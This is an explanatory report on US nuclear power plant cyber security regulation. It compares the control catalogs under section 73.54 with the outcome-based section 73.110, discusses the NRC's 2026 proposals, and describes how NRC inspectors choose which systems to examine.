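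The second is a feedwater controller, which regulates the flow of water that the plant boils into steam. Suppose it has no role in any safety system, but a false command could stop the flow and force the reactor to shut down. Under the 2017 guide, it belongs in the balance of plant class and needs the seven baseline measures and six further controls, mostly on accounts and passwords. Under the revised test, it stays on the list because the shutdown would cut electrical output to zero within minutes. If a false command could reduce output by only a tenth, the licensee could remove the controller from the list.

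The name of the system a device belongs to is not enough to classify it. NEI 13-10 lists the digital governors on turbine-driven auxiliary feedwater pumps as Direct, although they also control the supply of water, because the plant relies on those pumps to remove heat when the main supply fails.

The third device is a digital telephone that control room staff use to alert local authorities. It supports only an emergency function. If staff also have a satellite phone, know how to use it and test both regularly, the 2017 guide puts the telephone in the emergency class with four baseline measures. Under the 2022 guidance, the licensee may be able to leave it off the list. A second desk phone would not be an adequate backup if both phones used the same exchange, because an attacker who disabled the exchange would cut off both. If guards also relied on the telephone to coordinate their response,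 it would not qualify for the emergency class.

The guide's worked example is a system that automatically calls emergency staff in to the plant. An outside company runs it from Tennessee, with a backup site in Arizona. If it fails, employees at a corporate operations centre call the staff over a separate phone system. The plant activates the automatic system every quarter and checks its contact list every 180 days, so staff would probably discover a failure before an emergency.

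### Connected devices that a licensee might miss

By March 2014, inspectors had found violations in which licensees failed to identify assets that needed protection. The Institute noted that these violations had low safety significance and cited them as evidence that the rule was too broad. The violations also show that a licensee can list hundreds of minor devices and still miss one that should be on the list.

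In July 2012 the NRC accepted the industry's guidance, NEI 10-04, except for two sections. One omitted some security systems that the rule covers. The other did not specify that the rule covers test and maintenance equipment for safety systems even when it is not permanently connected. The NRC resolved the problem with test equipment in March 2017, in an unpublished answer to an industry question, and the 2022 edition of NEI 10-04 corrected the section on security systems.

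Test equipment is easy to overlook because it performs no plant function. Suppose technicians use a laptop twice a year to update the reactor protection module. A licensee that looked only for devices whose failure could damage the core would not list the laptop, but malware on it could reach the module during an update. The licensee would find the laptop by listing everything that connects to the module, including during maintenance.

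Permanently connected devices can be just as easy to underestimate. The water purification controller at Browns Ferry may be an example. If it did flood the plant's control network with traffic in 2006, a device with a minor job stopped two pumps and forced a shutdown. A list based only on what each device does would have understated the controller's importance.

An unnecessary entry on the list is easier to correct than a missing one, because its yearly paperwork and costs give the licensee a continuing reason to find and remove it. A missing device goes unnoticed until an inspector or an attacker finds it. When the consequences of a compromise are uncertain, it is therefore safer to put the device in a class with lighter requirements than to remove it from the list, because the licensee must still control portable media and review any change that might give the device a new connection.

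## Applying the catalog of security controls

Once a device is on the list of critical digital assets (CDAs), the licensee must decide how to protect it. Section 73.54 requires security controls but does not name any. In early 2010, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the nuclear industry filled that gap with two guides, each containing a long catalog of controls. Nearly every US plant must now follow the industry's catalog, although the rule does not mention it.

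### From a goal to a list

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Regulatory Guide 5.71 describes section 73.54 as a performance-based requirement, which sets a result and lets the licensee choose the measures. A licensee may follow the guide or propose another way of achieving that result.

NRC staff adapted their controls from two publications by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a catalog for government computers and a guide to industrial control systems. NIST groups its controls into baselines according to how much harm a compromise would do. The staff reasoned that every CDA supports functions that protect public health and safety, so they started from the "high impact" baseline for all of them. At first, this meant that a backup valve indicator needed the same controls as a reactor protection module. The industry's consequence classes later gave less important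 devices a shorter list.

The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Cyber Security Plan for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2010), known as NEI 08-09, draws on the same federal standards. It includes a template for the licensee's cyber security plan. The licensee fills in details such as its site name and network design, and the Institute advises against changing the rest. The plan commits the licensee to the controls in the guide's appendices. Because the approved plan is part of the plant's licence, controls that began as optional guidance become enforceable.

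By January 2026, 54 of the 55 operating plants had plans based on NEI 08-09, and one had used Regulatory Guide 5.71, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Cybersecurity Inspection Program* (2026). The audit reports 147 controls in each guide. The appendices of NEI 08-09 have 138 numbered headings, many of which contain several duties, so the total depends on what counts as one control.

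The catalog has three kinds of controls. Technical controls, such as passwords and automatic logs, work inside the equipment. Operational controls are things people do, such as locking up memory sticks and training staff. Management controls cover decisions about risk and purchasing, such as which security terms to put in a supplier's contract. Some controls are very specific. Under the control on unnecessary software, for example, licensees are supposed to remove unused device drivers, instant messaging programs and games.

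### Three ways to address a control

Under the 2010 template, a licensee can address a control for a particular device in any of three ways:

1. Apply the control as written.
2. Use an alternative, with a written analysis confirming that it protects the device at least as well.
3. Leave the control out, with a written explanation of why the attack pathway it guards against does not exist for that device.

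Regulatory Guide 5.71 is stricter. It allows this choice only for technical controls and expects licensees to apply all the operational and management controls.

Both guides tell licensees not to apply a control that would harm a safety, security or emergency preparedness function. If security software would slow a reactor protection module's response, for instance, the licensee has to leave it off and protect the module another way.

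### An old controller that cannot run the software

Alternatives are especially useful for old equipment. Suppose the controller for the cooling-water pump in the earlier invented example dates from the 1990s. One control in NEI 08-09 calls for a host intrusion detection system, which is software on the device that monitors for unauthorised programs and unusual account use, and alerts staff. The controller has only enough memory for its pump program, so it cannot run this software.

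The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Evaluating and Documenting Use of Alternative Cyber Security Controls / Countermeasures* (2018) gives a method for such cases. The licensee first checks all five attack pathways, using questions the NRC wrote to judge the significance of inspection findings.

| Pathway | What the licensee asks | Answer for the pump controller |
|---|---|---|
| Physical access | Could anyone without access authorisation handle the device? | No. It is in a locked cabinet in a guarded area |
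| Supply chain | Do staff install the supplier's updates without testing them elsewhere first? Does the supplier have poorly protected remote access? | No. Staff test updates on a spare controller, and the supplier has no remote access |
| Portable media | Can a memory stick or portable computer connect to it? | Yes. A technician connects a laptop twice a year |
| Wired network | Does it have a working connection to any network? | Yes. It sends readings out through a one-way device |
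| Wireless | Does it have a working wireless adapter of any kind? | No |

Next, the licensee identifies what the missing software would have done, which in this case is detect malicious code arriving from the laptop or over the network and raise an alarm. The alternative has to address both pathways. The licensee could scan the laptop before each visit and compare the controller's program with an approved copy afterwards. For the network, it could install a separate sensor that alerts staff to unusual messages. The licensee then adds the analysis to the controller's assessment record.

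The licensee could not simply omit this control, because two pathways to the controller are open. But the controller has no wireless adapter, so the licensee could omit the control that restricts wireless access.

The alternative is weaker than the software in one respect, because staff compare the programs only after a visit, whereas the software would monitor the controller continuously. Malicious code that acted immediately could stop the pump before staff finished comparing them.

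That weakness might have ruled out the alternative under the 2010 template, which required an alternative to provide "the same or greater" protection. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Change Descriptions and Justifications* (2017) replaced this test with a requirement that the alternative mitigate the threat the original control addresses. The NRC's May 2017 inspection procedure used similar wording.

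The Institute called the change editorial because no measure can eliminate a route of attack. That is a good reason to remove the word "eliminate" from the old text, but it does not explain why the licensee no longer has to show that an alternative protects as well as the original control. The Institute had also complained that the old test excluded measures that were good enough, so the change clearly lowered the standard. A lower standard may be sensible for a controller that cannot run the software at all.

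### The arithmetic of controls and devices

The template requires a licensee to document how it addressed each technical control for each CDA. The hypothetical plant described earlier has 1,000 CDAs, so considering all 147 controls separately for each one would require 147,000 decisions. At half an hour each, they would take 73,500 hours, or about 41 years for one person working 1,800 hours a year.

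The total should be lower in practice, because many operational and management controls apply to the whole site. The headings in NEI 08-09 classify 70 controls as technical and 68 as operational or managerial. If the licensee documented each of the 68 only once, it would make (70 × 1,000) + 68 = 70,068 decisions, or about 19 years of work. If it could also sort its devices into 100 groups of near-identical equipment and assess each group together, the total would fall to 7,068 decisions, or about two years. These estimates assume half an hour per decision, but a difficult case such as the old pump controller could take days.

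Some of the work is recurring. The NEI 08-09 template calls for a review of each device's log every 31 days, which comes to about 11,800 reviews a year for 1,000 devices. A licensee also checks that its controls are still in place, and the template suggests doing this at least every 24 months. To allow some flexibility in scheduling, the template counts a task as on time if staff complete it within 1.25 times the stated interval. Staff can therefore do a 31-day review after 38 days, but the template warns against using the extension merely for convenience.

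### Security levels and one-way devices

Network design can protect many devices at once. Regulatory Guide 5.71 gives an example with five levels, arranged like the physical areas of a plant, from the public area outside to the vital area at the centre. Devices that support safety and security functions are in Level 4, the most protected. Data may flow only outwards, from Level 4 to Level 3 and from Level 3 to Level 2, and a device at a lower level may not start communicating with one at a higher level. NRC staff prefer CDAs to be isolated from all other digital devices where feasible.

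The template in NEI 08-09 offers two examples with four levels. In the first, air gaps or one-way devices separate safety equipment from all other CDAs. In the second, they separate Level 3 from Level 2, but only a firewall and an intrusion detection system separate Level 3 from the safety equipment in Level 4. An attacker who reached Level 3 in the second design, perhaps through an infected laptop, could try to reach the safety equipment without facing a one-way device.

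The Nuclear Energy Institute lets a licensee describe a one-way device briefly in its plan. A firewall's protection depends on its settings, so a licensee that relies on one has to include its criteria for deciding which traffic to let through.

In 2017, the Nuclear Energy Institute added exceptions to the isolation rules. One covers guards' phones and radios, which need two-way communication because guards have to talk to the local police. Another covers plants where the system that collects readings exchanges data in both directions with safety devices. The Institute argued that the one-way device protecting the collection system also helps protect the safety devices, and that an intrusion detection or prevention system between the collection system and the safety devices adds further protection. The exception for guards is hard to avoid, but the exception for the collection system carries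 more risk, because an attacker who took control of that system would have a two-way connection to a safety device.

Staff still have to use a laptop or memory stick to carry software updates past a one-way device, so the catalog also restricts portable media. NEI 08-09 requires portable devices to be as secure as the equipment they serve and to stay within one security level, so a technician could not use the pump controller's laptop at an office desk. Staff may not connect unauthorised media. The licensee must disable unneeded ports, use malware scanners from more than one supplier, and wipe media before reusing or discarding them.

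### Milestones 1 to 8

Licensees could not do all this at once, so they carried out their plans in eight milestones. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Inspection Procedure 71130 Attachment 10 Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the main work in milestones 1 to 7:

- form a qualified assessment team
- identify all critical systems and CDAs
- separate the more secure network levels from the less secure ones
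- control portable media and mobile devices
- extend the programme against malicious insiders to people who work with cyber security assets
- apply controls to the CDAs in the most important systems

Inspectors checked this work for problems and then checked that licensees had corrected them. Milestone 8 was full implementation of the programme, and the NRC inspected it between 2017 and 2021.

The order makes sense because some steps depend on others and some protect more equipment for the same effort. A licensee needs a qualified team to identify its devices, and must identify a device before assigning it to a network level. Separating the levels then protects every device behind the boundary, including those that staff may not assess individually for years. Controls on portable media restrict an important route that the boundary leaves open, and the insider programme deals with people authorised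 to use the equipment. Applying controls device by device takes the most work, so it was reasonable to begin with the most important systems.

The disadvantage was that many less important devices had to rely on these broad protections for years. While the NRC inspected full implementation, the industry was still issuing addenda to explain what the controls in NEI 08-09 required, so licensees had to complete their programmes as the guidance changed.

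### Revision 1 of Regulatory Guide 5.71

The NRC published Revision 1 of its guide *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* on February 3, 2023. According to the official notice, the revision refers to the industry's guidance on identifying and protecting CDAs and clarifies the advice on defence in depth. It also reflects newer publications from NIST and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The trade publication Utility Dive reported that the 160-page guide also dealt with issues from inspections and drew on information from cyber attacks in the United States and abroad.

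Part of the revision began in March 2021, when the chairman of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of experts that advises the Commission, wrote a letter raising concerns about one-way communication between plant systems. Gavrilas (2023) told the commissioners in *Response to SRM-CTH210414-NSIR, Issuance of Regulatory Guide 5.71, Revision 1* that NRC staff had reviewed the issue and recommended making reactor designers more aware of the security controls they could build into a new plant. Revision 1 therefore explains how designers can use it with the NRC's guide to computers in safety systems. Designers who plan early could avoid the old controller's problem by choosing equipment that supports the required software.

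Revision 1 probably had little direct effect on existing plants, because all but one had based their plans on NEI 08-09. The NRC has since drafted a second revision.

### The case for a catalog

A catalog gives licensees specific measures to take even when they know little about the attacker. For example, a licensee can disable an unused port without knowing who might attack through it, and neither an amateur nor a foreign intelligence service can then use that port to attack the device.

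The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also argued that NIST's controls were based on well-understood threats and countermeasures, and that they had been through peer review and industry comment. Licensees that wrote their own lists would probably have missed some useful measures. They would also have found it harder to share work, because each plant's list would have been different.

Specific controls are also easier to inspect. An inspector can see whether a port is disabled or whether staff changed a password within the required 92 days, but would find it much harder to judge whether a system is "adequately protected", the standard section 73.54 sets.

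However, many controls are less specific than they look. The password control in NEI 08-09 sets the 92-day interval but no minimum length, requiring only enough length and complexity "for the required security". The NRC Office of the Inspector General found that both guides lack detail on how far licensees should take each control and how to evaluate the result. Licensees learn what the NRC expects through discussions during inspections and at meetings, but there is no record of them. Some licensees told the auditors that unclear guidance had caused many of the findings against them.

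### The case against a catalog

Critics can object first to the paperwork, because a licensee has to justify in writing each control that it replaces or leaves out. During inspections in 2017 and 2018, some licensees had not adequately explained their alternative controls. The Nuclear Energy Institute acknowledged that this made it harder for inspectors to tell whether a device was badly protected or only badly documented. When inspectors can't tell, their finding is weak evidence about the device's security.

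Some controls also suit office computers better than industrial equipment. The Nuclear Energy Institute gave several examples when it revised the catalog in 2017:

- **Unused accounts.** The 2010 catalog called for disabling accounts after 31 days without use. Staff may not log in to some plant devices for up to two years, so they could find themselves locked out when they needed access.
- **Failed logs.** If a device could no longer record events, one of the listed responses was to shut it down. Doing this to a pump controller could stop the pump.
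- **Vulnerability scans.** These tests search equipment for known weaknesses over a network. The Institute said they could disrupt control networks and were not feasible for standalone devices.
- **Internal design.** One control called for separating security functions from other functions inside a device, which generally only the manufacturer can do.

The Institute wanted a less demanding catalog, so it had a reason to look for bad examples. But its examples are specific enough for an engineer to check, and the 2006 Browns Ferry shutdown supports its concern about scanning, since heavy network traffic stopped the pump controllers there. The ban on controls that would harm a plant function should have prevented the worst results, but it also added paperwork because the licensee had to find and justify an alternative each time.

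A more basic problem is that the controls have little visible connection to the design basis threat (DBT). The template commits the licensee to defend against the DBT and cites a secret NRC guide to the attacker's characteristics. But the controls come from general computer security standards, and neither public catalog matches them to particular attacker capabilities. If the NRC assumed a much more skilled attacker, the list of controls would stay the same.

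In the pump example, an independent measurement would reveal the falsified flow readings, but none of the headings in NEI 08-09 is about independent measurements. A licensee could therefore address every control on the list and still not detect the attack.

Regulatory Guide 5.71 partly addresses this problem. After applying the controls, a licensee must analyse how well they work and look for remaining weaknesses, including with scans. If it finds a gap, it may need measures that are not in the catalog. The Institute's 2017 changes made scans optional for equipment in use. That was a reasonable response to the risk of disruption, but it removed one way of checking whether the listed controls were enough.

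The Institute also deleted a control that called for using different kinds of technology, which can keep one software flaw from disabling everything at once. It reasonably pointed out that NIST did not include the control in any baseline and that only designers could apply it. It also argued, less convincingly, that reactor design rules already required such diversity, citing the rule that a plant must withstand any single failure. Identical backups can protect against a single failure but still share the same software flaws.

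## Requirements set by outcome instead of by control

Under section 73.54, licensees ended up applying a long list of controls to a long list of devices. In March 2026 the NRC adopted an alternative for new reactors, section 73.110, which starts from the harm an attack must not cause. A licensee must protect a computer only if an attack on it could cause that harm, and the strength of the protection depends on how serious the harm would be.

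Section 73.110 belongs to Part 53, a package of licensing rules the NRC wrote for reactors of any type. The agency had designed its existing cyber guidance for large reactors cooled by ordinary water. Some newer designs are much smaller or use other coolants, so an attack on the same kind of computer could have very different results. A company licensed under Part 53 may follow either section 73.110 or section 73.54.

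### The two consequences in section 73.110

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Technology-inclusive requirements for protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks* (2026) lists two consequences of a cyber attack. In the first, the attack harms a digital safety, security or emergency preparedness function that prevents a release of radioactive material large enough to give people outside the plant more than a set dose. In the second, it harms a digital security function needed for the plant's physical protection. For example, a hacker could turn off the intrusion alarms so that thieves can reach nuclear material.

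The dose gives the first consequence a numerical threshold. In the NRC's older licensing rules, the corresponding limit is 25 rem in any two hours for a person at the edge of the area the plant controls, which is five times the yearly limit for a US radiation worker. The number helps a licensee decide which computers matter, but it does not authorize a release that large.

The regulation's wording fits emergency equipment poorly, because a telephone for alerting local authorities cannot prevent a release. The 2024 draft of the NRC's guide to the section, *Establishing Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants*, did not mention emergency preparedness in its wording of the first consequence. The final guide (2026) includes emergency functions on the ground that a plant needs them to recover from sabotage and limit the harm. A licensee that read only the regulation might leave out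 its emergency telephones.

### Sections 73.54 and 73.110 compared

Both sections refer to the same design basis threat (DBT), cover the same kinds of attack and have similar requirements for training and for reviewing changes. The table shows the main differences.

| Subject | Section 73.54 | Section 73.110 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | High assurance of adequate protection | Reasonable assurance of adequate protection |
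| Functions covered | All safety, important-to-safety, security and emergency preparedness functions, with their support systems | Functions whose compromise could cause one of the two consequences |
| Finding the assets | Analyse the plant's systems and identify those that need protection | Analyse what attacks on those systems could cause, then identify the assets |
| Security controls | Apply them to the protected assets | Apply them according to each asset's importance to safety and security |
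| Defence in depth | Detect, respond to and recover from attacks | Detect, delay, respond to and recover from attacks that could cause one of the consequences |
| Site analysis | Stays at the plant, where inspectors can examine it | Goes into the cyber security plan, which the NRC reviews |
| Programme reviews | Part of the physical security reviews | Separate reviews, with a frequency that depends on each element's importance |

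The change from "high" to "reasonable" assurance matters least, since the NRC already treats the two phrases as equivalent. The narrower set of functions matters most, and it is why the NRC needs to see the analysis before it grants a licence. A mistaken analysis under section 73.110 could exclude most of the plant's computers, whereas one under section 73.54 might leave one device off a list.

### Three levels of analysis

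The NRC's guide describes one acceptable way to do the analysis, in up to three stages. The licensee can stop once it has shown that a cyber attack cannot cause either consequence.

1. **Facility level.** The licensee uses its existing safety and security assessments to check whether the plant's design and physical protection already prevent both consequences.
2. **Function level.** If they do not, it works out how an attacker could reach and compromise the functions that matter. It then looks for measures that close a route completely, such as a one-way device or a ban on wireless equipment.
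3. **System level.** For any attack that remains possible, it traces the detailed steps and adds measures that have to work during the attack, such as intrusion detection. It also applies controls to the individual systems, taken from the catalog in Regulatory Guide 5.71.

The licensee therefore uses the catalog last, and only for systems that still need it. Drake (2026), a network engineer at Sandia, presents this as part of a move from protecting assets to protecting functions.

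The NRC encourages designers to avoid cyber risk altogether by using analog equipment or passive features, which work through gravity or natural air flow without commands from a computer. But it warns that maintaining such equipment may still involve a computer. For example, a digital calibration tool tampered with before delivery could set an analog instrument incorrectly.

Under the guide, an attack on a support system also has no "adverse impact" on the safety function if it makes a safety system act as designed, for instance by shutting the reactor down, and does not result in sabotage of the reactor. This exclusion is sensible for public safety, although the plant's owner would lose a day's electricity production.

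### One reactor design under both rules

A hypothetical design shows how much the two sections can differ. A small gas-cooled reactor has a digital module that drops the control rods when the core gets too hot. A separate temperature switch with no software does the same job. If the fan that circulates the gas stops, heat escapes through the reactor's walls into the surrounding air quickly enough to keep the fuel intact. According to the safety analysis, even if the fan and the digital module both fail, nobody outside the plant would receive a dose close to the limit.

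| Device | Section 73.54 | Section 73.110 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital shutdown module | Covered as a safety system | Probably not covered, because the switch and the air cooling prevent a release |
| Fan controller | Covered if the fan is important to safety or its failure would shut down the plant | Probably not covered |
| Turbine controller | Covered if its compromise would soon cut electrical output to zero | Probably not covered |
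| Tool for calibrating the temperature switch | Covered as test equipment for a safety system | Covered if a wrong setting could contribute to a release |
| Guards' alarm console | Covered | Covered under the second consequence |
| Emergency telephone | Covered unless staff have an adequate independent alternative | Probably not covered if no attack could cause a release above the limit |

Under section 73.110 the licensee could concentrate on the alarm console and the calibration tool, whereas under section 73.54 it would spend most of its effort on devices that could not hurt anyone outside the plant. Requirements set by outcome work best in a case like this, where a safer reactor design leaves the licensee with less to protect.

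Leaving out the turbine controller might again give the plant two cyber regulators, the problem the NRC tried to solve with its 2010 decision on balance of plant equipment.

The result also depends on the design staying as the analysts described it. If the licensee later fitted computer-controlled shutters to the air ducts to keep the building warm in winter, an attacker who closed the shutters, stopped the fan and disabled the digital module would remove the main reasons for leaving those devices out. The licensee has to evaluate changes to protected assets, but the air ducts were not a digital asset, so its procedures would need to treat any change to passive cooling as a possible cyber change.

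A mistake in the original analysis would be just as serious. Safety analysts have traditionally studied breakdowns, which happen more or less at random, while an attacker can choose the worst combination of failures and the worst moment. According to the NRC's guide, separate assessments at three levels reduce the chance that one error will make the whole programme ineffective. A licensee that stops after the first level loses that protection. Section 73.54 would have kept the shutdown module on the list whatever the analysts concluded about air cooling.

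### The NRC's June 2026 proposal

On June 23, 2026, three months after adopting Part 53, the NRC proposed *Modernizing Security Requirements*, which would change its security rules for other reactors. A May 2025 executive order had directed the agency to revise its regulations. The 253-page document covers subjects from drug testing to spent fuel storage, according to Nuclear News' *NRC proposes security regulation changes* (2026).

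In its press release, the NRC (2026) promised to replace "decades-old prescriptive requirements" with a performance-based framework. That description fits the physical security rules better than the cyber rule, which the NRC says in the proposal is already performance-based. The cyber changes are correspondingly modest:

- **A choice for new plants.** Companies that obtain operating licences under the older Parts 50 and 52 after the rule takes effect could use section 73.110 instead of 73.54. Existing plants would stay under 73.54.
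- **Reasonable assurance.** The phrase would replace "high assurance" in section 73.54.
- **Separate reviews.** Licensees would review their cyber programmes independently of their physical security programmes, at intervals that reflect each element's importance to safety.
- **Simpler reporting.** Licensees would report cyber attacks through the general channels for safety and security events, and the NRC would withdraw its separate guide to cyber notifications.

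The reporting change would eliminate some useful reports as well as duplicate paperwork. The current section 73.77 covers events that harmed a safety, security or emergency preparedness function and events that could have done so. The proposed text covers only an attack that "adversely impacted a safety or security function". If a technician found malicious code on a laptop before connecting it to a controller, the new section would not require a report because no harm had occurred. The general reporting rules might still cover some of these cases. But the NRC introduced cyber reporting in 2015 mainly so that one plant's discovery could warn the others, and a failed attack can be as useful a warning as a successful one.

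The proposal also came with a draft second revision of Regulatory Guide 5.71, which appears in the NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guides* (2026) beside a draft revision of the guide to section 73.110. The new version of 5.71 would drop about 19 per cent of the controls to focus on "safety and security over general cybersecurity hygiene". If that percentage applies to the 147 controls that the Inspector General counted, about 28 would be removed. The new version would also let licensees take credit for good practices they already follow outside the guide.

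Existing plants would not automatically benefit, since all but one follow the industry's catalog instead. A new plant that chose section 73.54 could use the shorter list from the start. Whether the cut would weaken protection depends on the control and the device. Dropping a rule about office-style user accounts would make little difference to a controller that has no accounts. Dropping routine measures such as removing unneeded software could weaken protection, because they also guard against flaws that nobody has discovered.

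Proposed changes to the physical security rules could further reduce the cyber programme at some new plants. Under the proposed section 73.55, a licensee would be exempt from most physical protection requirements if it could show, without relying on guards or operators, that attackers had no achievable target set. The cyber rules would still apply. But if the hypothetical gas-cooled reactor qualified for the exemption and used section 73.110, the second consequence would cover little, because it concerns the computers needed for physical protection. The first consequence might cover only the calibration tool.

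The NRC estimates that the whole proposal, which covers much besides cyber security, would save $45.2 million a year. The comment period closed on July 27, 2026. The agency has since completed other rules under the same executive order. One lets reactor applicants reuse data from military and Department of Energy projects, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. Another, which appeared on November 3, changed the procedure for licensing hearings, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). The NRC does not appear to have issued a final security rule by mid-November. If it keeps its proposed timetable, the rule will take effect 30 days after publication and licensees will have 180 days to comply.

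### Fuel facilities and British nuclear sites

The NRC had tried to regulate by consequence before. In October 2017 its staff sent the Commission a draft rule for plants that make or process nuclear fuel. These plants differ widely, and a worker at one may be in more danger from toxic chemicals than from radiation. The draft therefore started from "consequences of concern", which included harmful exposures and the loss of protection for nuclear material. A licensee would have had to protect a device only if an attack on it could lead to such a consequence and no other means would prevent that consequence.

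The draft did not become a regulation. Facilities with weapons-usable material still have to defend against the cyber attack in the DBT, but fuel facilities have no public equivalent of section 73.54. No licensee ever had to comply with the draft, so the fact that it wasn't adopted doesn't show that the method fails in practice. Section 73.110 uses a similar idea and is also untested.

Britain has more experience with requirements set by outcome. In 2017 its nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), replaced a more prescriptive set of model standards with its Security Assessment Principles. An operator now writes a security plan that explains how it will achieve the required outcomes, and ONR decides whether to approve it. The government gives operators a secret description of the attackers they should plan for, so the British system, like the American one, still starts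 from a stated adversary.

In 2024 a court fined Sellafield Ltd, which runs Britain's largest nuclear site, £332,500 for cyber security offences between 2019 and 2023. ONR had found no evidence that anyone exploited the weaknesses, but the company admitted breaking commitments in its approved plan, including one to have authorised testers check its systems every year. Although ONR regulates by outcome, its prosecution relied on specific commitments like those in a catalog of controls.

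### What an outcome-based rule needs

The British case fits a general difficulty, which is that a licensee can be told what to achieve and still not know whether it has achieved it. To find out, it needs to know which attacker to plan for, have some way to measure success, and have someone competent check its reasoning.

Suppose two companies build the same reactor, with four digital pump controllers from one supplier. The first assumes an attacker who can take over one controller, and finds that the other three pumps keep the core cool. The second assumes an attacker who knows of a flaw in that controller model and can stop all four pumps, and finds that the dose would exceed the limit. Only the second company protects the controllers, although both analysed the same outcome honestly. Section 73.110 does not determine which company is right, because the public DBT does not describe the cyber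 attacker. Unless the secret adversary documents settle the question, NRC reviewers have to decide it for each application.

Supporters can reply that a good design makes the attacker's skill irrelevant. If someone who controlled every computer in the plant still could not cause a large release, the licensee would not need to know whether that person was an amateur or worked for a foreign government. This argument is strong for reactors with passive cooling and mechanical shutdown, but it does not apply to plants that rely on digital equipment to shut down or cool the core. The two companies' disagreement remains for those plants.

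Success is hard to measure because engineers have established methods for calculating the dose from a given release, but no comparable method for calculating whether an attacker could cause that release. A year without a successful attack is weak evidence of security, since nobody may have tried. When neither the licensee nor the regulator can measure the result, inspectors tend to check what they can see, such as documents and individual controls. The rule then works much like a catalog of controls, except that each licensee has written its own.

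However, a licensee can measure part of the outcome. In the earlier example of a room that takes four hours to overheat, the licensee could disable the cooling controller in a drill and time the staff's response. If they take one hour, the licensee has good evidence that it could limit the damage from that attack, whoever carried it out. The drill does not show how hard the controller would be to break into, or what would happen if the attacker had also falsified the temperature readings. NRC inspectors can also make some use of performance tests.

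The NRC's most immediate problem is its need for skilled assessors. A reviewer of a section 73.110 analysis has to understand the reactor's physics well enough to judge the claim about passive cooling, and computer attacks well enough to notice the calibration tool. FedScoop reported that the agency was losing staff at an unusually high rate and that the White House's 2027 budget proposal would cut nearly 200 more full-time employees. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the people who had left were "the very senior, most experienced folks". He was describing the whole agency, so his remark does not show that its cyber reviewers are short of experience.

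The NRC may also get less outside expert advice. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards prompted part of the first revision of Regulatory Guide 5.71. On November 17, 2026, the NRC published a rule that would limit the committee to reviews the law requires and to "novel or noteworthy" safety issues, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The committee would also lose its right to recommend a new regulation and receive an answer within 90 days. The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the agency receives significant objections.

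Without enough skilled reviewers, an agency may accept a flawed analysis because nobody can find the flaw. It may also become cautious and ask every applicant for the familiar catalog of controls, so the licensee has to implement them as well as do the analysis. Supporters could answer that an outcome-based rule requires fewer judgements from reviewers than thousands of device assessments do, and that a company building ten identical reactors can reuse one analysis. Reuse would save a lot of work, but it would also copy any mistake to all ten reactors.

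A catalog's authors need much the same knowledge to imagine attackers, judge whether a measure works and understand the equipment. If they get it wrong, every licensee applies the wrong controls. A public catalog's mistakes may be no less common, but outsiders can find them more easily because many experts can examine the catalog. Only a few people will see a particular plant's analysis, parts of which may be secret.

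A regulator that doubts it can check these analyses could keep a few inexpensive controls mandatory for every digital device, whatever the licensee concludes about consequences. It could reasonably start with the industry's four baseline measures for emergency equipment, which include controlling portable media and reviewing changes. At the invented gas-cooled reactor, someone would still have to scan the laptop before connecting it to the shutdown module, and someone would have to review the new shutters before the licensee installed them.

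## How an NRC cyber security inspection is carried out

The NRC checks that operating US plants comply with the cyber security rule once every three years under inspection procedure 71130.10, whose current version took effect on January 1, 2026. Two inspectors from a regional office and one technical expert spend a week at the plant. The NRC budgets about 70 hours for the inspection, or 35 for each inspector. The team cannot examine hundreds of critical digital assets (CDAs) in that time, so it looks closely at a few systems.

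### Document requests before the visit

The team starts requesting documents about four months before it arrives. The NRC Office of the Inspector General sets out the expected timetable, which inspectors do not always follow.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 120 days before the visit | The team requests general information, such as security procedures, control assessments and the network design |
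| 12 weeks before | The licensee replies |
| 8 weeks before | The team requests details of the devices it has chosen to examine |
| 4 weeks before | The licensee replies |
| The Friday before | The team sends its remaining questions |
| First day on site | The licensee answers them |

Questions that come up during the visit make up a fourth round, which the licensee answers while the team is there.

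### Choosing three critical systems

The team chooses three critical systems, one each from the safety, important-to-safety and security categories. It concentrates on systems the licensee has changed since the last inspection. If nothing has changed, inspectors can search the National Vulnerability Database, a public list of software flaws, for entries that affect the plant's equipment. They may exclude low-consequence devices, such as those in the balance of plant. The NRC tells inspectors to stop at three systems if examining more would add nothing to their assessment.

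For security systems, inspectors consider what the licensee would have to do if the system failed. If a badge reader broke, for instance, the licensee might have to post a guard at the door. For the other two categories, inspectors can use a number called the Birnbaum value.

The Birnbaum value comes from the plant's probabilistic risk assessment, a model that estimates how often combinations of failures would damage the reactor core. It measures how much that estimate depends on one component:

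Birnbaum value = core damage frequency with the component failed − core damage frequency with the component working

The NRC treats a component as risk-significant if its Birnbaum value is greater than 10⁻⁶, or one in a million, per year. This value is how much higher the estimated frequency of core damage would be if the component were out of action all year than if it always worked. Suppose a model estimates that core damage would occur 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ times a year, or once in 50,000 years, if the controller of a cooling-water pump always worked, and 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ times a year if the controller were out of action all year. The controller's Birnbaum value would be 6 × 10⁻⁶, which is six times the threshold. If losing a ventilation controller raised the estimate only to 2.05 × 10⁻⁵, that controller's value would be 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is below the threshold.

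The Birnbaum value does not depend on how often the component fails by chance. If the pump controller had a one in 1,000 chance of being out of action, its random failures would add only 6 × 10⁻⁹ to the yearly frequency, so it would look unimportant. But an attacker can cause a failure that rarely happens by chance, so the Birnbaum value is a better guide to which devices need protection from attack.

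The calculation's main weakness is that it considers one component at a time. Four identical pump controllers might each have a value below the threshold, even if an attacker could stop them all through a shared software flaw. The calculation also assumes that the component has simply failed, so it may understate the harm from a device that gives operators false readings. The procedure partly makes up for these weaknesses by directing inspectors to consider complex systems, and firewalls, one-way devices and monitoring equipment, which may protect many other devices.

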